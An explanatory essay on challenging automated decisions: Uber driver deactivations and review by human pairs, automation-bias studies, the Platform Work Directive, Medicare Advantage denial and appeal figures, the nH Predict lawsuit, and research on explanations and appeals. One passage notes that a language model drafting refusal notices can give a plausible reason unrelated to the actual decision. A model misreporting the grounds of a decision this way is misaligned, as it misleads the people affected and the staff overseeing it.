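Uber's rule that two employees had to agree to deactivate a driver could have protected drivers. If each reviewer confirms 30% of false alarms and they judge independently, both will confirm only 9% of them. But if both start from the same signal and see the same data, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and both could confirm close to 30%.

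Experiments give good reason to worry about this. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed problems it failed to report. They also followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments, which were completely reliable, showed they were wrong. Access to the evidence was evidently not enough to prevent these mistakes.

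Reviewers don't always defer to an algorithm, though. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff at an American child-welfare hotline where a fault had caused a risk tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They were experienced and had information about each family besides the score. Uber's reviewers would be in a similar position if they talked to drivers.

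The order in which reviewers see information may also matter. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier meals, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that forced people to think before relying on a computer's advice, for example by making them decide before they saw it. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received it with an explanation, but they liked the designs less. Uber could show the first reviewer the trip records without revealing which rule the software had applied. This would take longer, and a fraud case made up of many small signals might be hard to judge that way.

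The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make the people who oversee them aware of this tendency to defer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a company can meet this duty and still make a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. That seems right, since a reviewer who knows about the tendency may still confirm every automated decision.

Outsiders therefore need a record of what reviewers do. *Unequal Uncertainty* recommends logging how uncertain the model was, whether the person agreed with it, and why. The share of decisions that reviewers reverse is useful but ambiguous. The New Mexico jail's low override rate for COMPAS, for example, could mean the software was usually right or that staff seldom questioned it.

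A second check can tell these apart. Suppose Uber's software flags 1,000 drivers and the reviewers clear 20, all of them innocent. Another team, which has not seen the first verdicts, investigates 100 of the remaining 980 cases, chosen at random, and finds 15 more innocent drivers. That suggests about 147 innocent drivers among the 980, so the reviewers found only about 12% of the innocent drivers (20 of 167). The Amsterdam court could have used figures like these to judge the quality of the review, but it had none and had to rely on whether Uber had spoken to the driver.

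### Why drivers combined their data

A driver can see that Uber blocked his account, but not whether it blocks many others for the same reason or how often drivers get their accounts back. Glenn Rodríguez learned how question 19 affected his COMPAS score by comparing forms with other prisoners. Unions and rights groups did something similar for drivers on a larger scale, by helping them request their data under the GDPR and combining the responses. The App Drivers and Couriers Union worked with Worker Info Exchange, which it wanted to manage its members' data, and the Swiss group PersonalData.io helped the French drivers.

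Uber and Ola argued that using the right of access in this way was an abuse. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, the District Court rejected this argument in 2021, holding that drivers may also want their data to clarify their employment status or gather evidence for a lawsuit. Lawmakers gave the right to individuals and did not design it for collective campaigns, but *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance* (2023) argues that it can serve such campaigns if courts remove the procedural barriers.

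Uber sent drivers some of their data as PDF files, which made it hard to analyze. Comparing thousands of trips requires a table that a computer can process. The Court of Appeal held that a PDF did not count as machine-readable (WageIndicator). The French drivers' complaint also led to a €10 million fine in December 2023, partly because Uber offered guidance on the data only in English and answered requests in a form that was hard to use (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber*, 2023).

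Data combined from many drivers can support claims that one driver's records could not. If one driver's hourly pay falls, the cause might be a change in the software, a quiet month or a change in his hours. In 2026 the foundation WIE International used trip data obtained through access requests to sue Uber over how its software sets drivers' pay and assigns trips. The consultancy Oxera analysed the data for the foundation and provisionally estimated that 48% of the drivers in the Dutch dataset were earning less per hour than before, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. For the British dataset the figures were 66.7% and £5,337 (WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*).

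These figures come from one side in a lawsuit. Drivers who have lost income are more likely to ask for their data, so the share among all drivers may be lower. Pay can also fall because more drivers are competing for the same passengers. Uber can test the estimate against its records of every trip, which the drivers do not have.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, fills several gaps in the drivers' rights. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, and most of its rules on automated decisions protect self-employed drivers as well as employees.

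The directive requires a person, not software, to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. A worker can also demand an explanation of any decision that software made or supported, which removes the limit that Metikoš criticised. Under these rules, the interviewed Uber driver would have been entitled to reasons.

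Workers can ask the platform to review a decision, and it must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. Platforms must have enough competent staff to oversee their software, with authority to override it, and may not punish them for doing so. The directive doesn't specify how long a reviewer should spend on each case, so a platform could still assign a reviewer 60 cases a day.

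The directive also supports collective challenges. Platforms must give workers a way to contact each other privately. They must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years and share the results with workers' representatives. Representatives could use this requirement to press platforms to disclose how many closed accounts reviewers restored.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. A directive generally does not bind a private company until a country has done so. If a government is late, a driver who loses his account still has to rely on the GDPR and argue about whether a person really made the decision.

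## Who challenges an automated refusal

Most of the rights in the earlier cases help only people who use them. An Uber driver has to ask for a review, and a German bank customer has to ask SCHUFA for an explanation. Figures reported by American health insurers show that few people challenge a refusal of care.

Medicare is the public health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. In 2024, 33 million people had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the coverage. For some services, such as chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing facility, these insurers require prior authorization, which means they must approve the service in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by a health policy research organisation, gives the latest figures:

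| | Number in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Overturned in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

Patients or their doctors appealed about one denial in nine, and about four in five appeals succeeded.

### Why four in five appeals does not mean four in five denials

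Based on these figures alone, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed could have been overturned, to 98%, if all of them could have been. Applying the success rate of appeals to those 3.6 million would mean that another 2.9 million were wrong. That estimate is probably too high, because people choose whether to appeal, and a doctor's office is more likely to spend time on a case it expects to win.

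An appeal can also succeed even if the insurer made no mistake. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a required document. In that case the insurer decided correctly based on the documents it had, but the patient still had to wait for care.

An auditor can avoid the problem by checking denials at random, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services did this for a 2022 report. Reviewers examined a sample of requests that 15 large insurers had denied during one week in June 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80%, but 13% of 4.1 million would still be more than 500,000 denials a year.

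There is some evidence that many people give up on cases they could win. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, yet more than 80% of appeals succeeded each year. If people had already been appealing all the strong cases, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have fallen noticeably. This evidence is only suggestive, because the kinds of denials may have changed over the same period.

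A high denial rate doesn't prove that the decisions are bad. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, requires prior authorization for far fewer services than privately run Medicare plans do. It denied 27.6% of requests in 2022, but only 28.7% of appeals against those denials succeeded.

None of these figures shows how often software was responsible. They count every denial, whether a doctor, a clerk or a program made it.

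### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, denied 12.8% of requests in 2024, the highest share among the large insurers. It also faces the best-known lawsuit over software in this field. The software, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that it compares the patient with a database of about six million others. UnitedHealth acquired the tool when it bought naviHealth for roughly $2.5 billion.

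Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate and others sued in November 2023.

In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing, the plaintiffs allege that nH Predict was the main factor in deciding how much care patients received. They say UnitedHealth made its nurses and doctors follow the tool's estimate instead of judging each patient's condition. UnitedHealth replies that its physicians made the decisions. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum said the tool only helps tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

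Both accounts could be partly true, since a doctor can sign every denial and still have little freedom to disagree with the estimate. Potter cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected days, and reports that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to the average of many patients, staff could extend one patient's stay only by shortening someone else's. Such a target would be strong evidence for the plaintiffs if they can prove that managers enforced it.

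The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" is much weaker. It comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients appealed about 0.2% of these denials and won about 90% of the appeals. For 100,000 denials, that would be about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. We can't tell from these figures how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

A very low appeal rate would not be surprising. Under Medicare's rules, a patient in a nursing facility may get only two days' notice that coverage is ending, and has to request a fast appeal by noon on the day before it ends. Someone who stays on and loses the appeal may have to pay for the extra days. A patient with a broken leg has to decide almost at once whether to take that risk, often without knowing how the insurer chose the date.

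### What the lawsuit can establish

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims. The remaining two concern UnitedHealth's contracts with its members, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The court therefore has to determine who made the decisions, as in the Uber cases, and may never have to rule on whether nH Predict's estimates were any good.

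This limits what the plaintiffs can see. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on:

- how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment
- the savings UnitedHealth expected on this kind of care when it bought naviHealth
- the pay and performance reviews of staff who recommended how much care to cover
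- its internal AI review board's oversight of the tool

UnitedHealth may withhold the tool's data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it, because the court did not consider them relevant to the breach of contract claim. The plaintiffs' experts may find out how managers expected staff to use the tool's estimate, but they cannot run the program on Lokken's record. They may still learn something about its accuracy, since UnitedHealth must hand over its internal analyses of the tool.

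The US District Court for the District of Minnesota also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the company naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both together, the increase can't be attributed to the tool alone. Some of the additional denials may also have been correct.

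The plaintiffs want compensation partly for overpaid premiums. They argue in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members would have paid less if they had known that nH Predict would replace the promised review. If the court accepts this, it could award money without working out which denials were wrong. In August 2026 the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add the defence that courts may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator.

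The case is moving slowly. UnitedHealth needed an extra month to produce its documents because some records went back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026). Frank Chester Perry was a plaintiff in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), but by September 2025 his estate had replaced him.

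UnitedHealth reviewed how it writes the medical policies that guide approvals and denials, and found minor problems. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that the review did not examine how staff apply those policies. The review therefore cannot show whether the company denies care correctly.

### How explanations affect trust and the wish to appeal

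Researchers have tested how people respond to explanations of unfavourable decisions, but have measured different outcomes. An explanation might make a person feel fairly treated, help her understand the decision, help her spot an error in it, or help her get the error corrected. One of these can happen without the others. Glenn Rodríguez, for instance, found the mistake in his COMPAS assessment, but the prison never corrected his score.

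Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of November 2026, gives the average answers on scales from 1 to 7:

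| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Confidence rose by 1.4 points, nearly a quarter of the scale's range. The intention to appeal fell by 0.8 or 0.93 points, about 13% or 16% of the range, so people who received an explanation still leaned towards appealing on average. The explanations worked largely by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

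Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, sees the explanations as a way to make the process feel fair. That benefits people who have lost a case, and it can save them from hopeless appeals. But the results do not separate correct rulings from wrong ones, and fewer appeals are a good outcome only if the drop is mainly in appeals against correct rulings. Suppose 1,000 people receive a refusal, 130 of them wrongly, and 40% appeal. If an explanation lowers that share to 30% in both groups, 87 people avoid a pointless appeal, but 13 people who should have won do not appeal.

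The press release describes an imagined ruling. People with their own money or liberty at stake may react differently, so the study can't show how many real appeals an explanation would prevent.

The style of an explanation seems to matter less than whether there is one. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) described fictional people whom a computer had refused a loan or promotion, charged more for car insurance, moved off an overbooked flight, or locked out of a bank account. It compared four kinds of explanation: how much each factor counted, what change would have altered the result, a similar past case, and statistics about groups of people.

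Participants rated the explanation styles differently mainly when they saw several of them. When they saw only one, the differences between the situations outweighed any effect of the explanation. The second result is closer to the position of a refused borrower, who normally sees only the lender's style. Binns and colleagues concluded that there may be no best style. They measured how just participants found the decisions, and deliberately did not test how well an explanation conveyed the model's logic. They also warned that a style could make a decision seem more just merely by exploiting people's biases.

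Feeling fairly treated is only loosely related to finding an explanation understandable. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), a small pilot, found that participants' ratings of the procedure's fairness correlated at 0.78 with their trust in the decision-maker, but only at 0.23 with how understandable they found the explanation. The second correlation was not statistically significant. Participants who knew more about AI also tended to rate the system as fairer. The understandability ratings are participants' own opinions, and a person can find an explanation clear and still misread it.

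Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, tested three safeguards, which were explanations, human oversight and a chance to appeal. Explanations and the chance to appeal both made decisions seem fairer. Human oversight had no such effect in the first experiment but did in a later study, where people's views also depended on who the human decision-maker was, the type of model and the source of the data. An operator could therefore improve its fairness ratings by announcing a right of appeal, even if the appeals never changed anything.

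### Whether people can spot a wrong decision

A person can understand a model well and still miss its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), in which people used a model to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing when it had made a large error, perhaps because the extra information distracted them from how unusual the apartment was.

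In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl asked people to guess someone's occupation from a short biography with the help of an AI recommendation. Explanations that highlighted certain words changed how fair the system seemed and how often people followed it, but did not help them tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. People overrode the system more often when it highlighted words that revealed gender and were unrelated to the job, whether or not its recommendation was correct.

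People also miss indirect discrimination. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped them notice when a model used a protected characteristic directly, but not when it used another feature as a stand-in. Telling people how the stand-in was related to the protected characteristic helped. An applicant who sees "postcode" among the reasons for her refusal would need to know how closely postcode follows race in her city.

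These three experiments are discouraging, but the participants were judging strangers. People affected by a decision know facts about themselves that the system may have wrong. The US Federal Trade Commission tested this in a study published in 2012, in which about 1,000 people checked their own credit reports with the help of a trained assistant. About a quarter found and disputed a mistake that might matter, and about four in five of those disputes led to a change. About 13% of all participants saw their credit score change, and about 5% saw it rise enough to put them in a better risk category.

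The studies measured these outcomes:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it |
|---|---|
| Feeling fairly treated | The Dublin researchers, Binns and colleagues, the 2021 pilot, Yurrita Semperena, Schoeffer and colleagues, the 2023 study of stand-ins |
| Understanding | The 2021 pilot (people's own ratings), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (a test) |
| Spotting an error or bias | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, Schoeffer and colleagues, the 2023 study of stand-ins, the Federal Trade Commission |
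| Getting an error corrected | The Federal Trade Commission |

The Dublin researchers also measured whether people intended to appeal, which comes before any correction. Only one study here followed real people as far as a correction. It gave them their own data and someone to help them read it, but it had no comparison group without that help, so it can't show how much the help contributed.

### Notices that say what is missing

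The credit report study is the best evidence for showing people the data behind a decision. A notice can also tell them what to do next. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that American agencies use AI to write notices that name the evidence a person would need to win an appeal. Such notices would suit prior authorization well. If an insurer denied a request because a scan was missing, a notice that said so could settle the matter in a day.

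The proposal comes with no test, but there is evidence that the wording of official letters affects whether people act on them. For *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (2015), Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli worked with the American tax authority to send letters to 35,050 people who had not claimed a tax credit despite an earlier notice. Many claimed it after this second letter, and more did so when the letter was simpler or showed the amount at stake. Appealing against a refusal takes more effort than claiming a credit, so the effect on appeals could be smaller.

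A notice written by a language model also has to give the real reason for the refusal. The hiring experiments showed that a model can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision, and a patient might then spend her few days collecting the wrong document. The insurer should take the missing item from its own record of the decision and use the model only to put it into plain words.

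### Help from advisers

People often need help from others to contest a decision. Yurrita Semperena interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals and found that their ability to contest its results depended on officials and third parties who helped them understand what had happened. The Arkansas recipients and the Uber drivers needed similar help.

It is less clear how much an adviser improves the result once a person has appealed. *Randomized Evidence in Legal Assistance* (2012), by James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak, describes an experiment in which Harvard law students offered to represent a random selection of people in disputes over unemployment benefit. The offer made no measurable difference to how many won, and it delayed the decisions. However, all the participants had already sought legal help, and many who received no offer found a representative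 elsewhere. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about people who would never have appealed alone, and they make up most of those whom insurers refuse.

An adviser may therefore help most before the appeal, by telling someone that the refusal looks wrong and when the deadline to challenge it is. That takes a phone call and perhaps a form, which costs much less than representation at a hearing.

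### Review without an appeal

Medicare Advantage already has a form of automatic review. An insurer that rejects an appeal must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient does not ask. This review happens only after a first appeal, so it did not cover the 3.6 million denials in 2024 that nobody appealed.

Reviewing all of those would be expensive but possible. The German committee allowed 15 minutes for a contested credit score. At that rate, the reviews would take about 900,000 hours, or about 500 full-time reviewers across the whole industry. At an hour each, they would take about 2,000 reviewers. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of current and former employees had been involved in notices ending coverage at that company alone.

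The larger difficulty is that both people see the same file, as Uber's pairs of reviewers do. If the first reviewer denied a request because a scan was missing, the second won't have the scan either. Automatic review would catch misread records and misapplied rules, but somebody has to contact the doctor when a request is incomplete. Insurers could begin by reviewing a random sample of denials, as the inspector general did, and then review every denial only for services where the sample turns up many mistakes.

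### Who has to prove what

In the BOSCO, Uber and SCHUFA cases, courts helped the claimants by putting much of the burden of proof on the operator, which has the records. But somebody still has to bring a case, and a claimant who wins may get only information, as three of the Uber drivers did.

A financial penalty could do more, because it would give insurers a reason to avoid wrong denials even when patients are unlikely to complain. Only about nine denials in 100 are reversed, so an insurer that denies too much rarely has to pay for the care. KFF mentions bills in Congress that would penalise Medicare Advantage insurers if appeals overturn their denials too often. An insurer could respond by denying more carefully, but also by rejecting more appeals. The penalty would work better if it were also based on reversals by the independent reviewer.

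Since 2026, insurers have had to publish the shares of requests that they approve, deny, and approve after an appeal. The government is also testing a way to collect figures for each plan and type of service, and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. Outsiders could then see whether insurers reverse denials of nursing-facility care, the kind at issue in the nH Predict lawsuit, more often than denials of other services.
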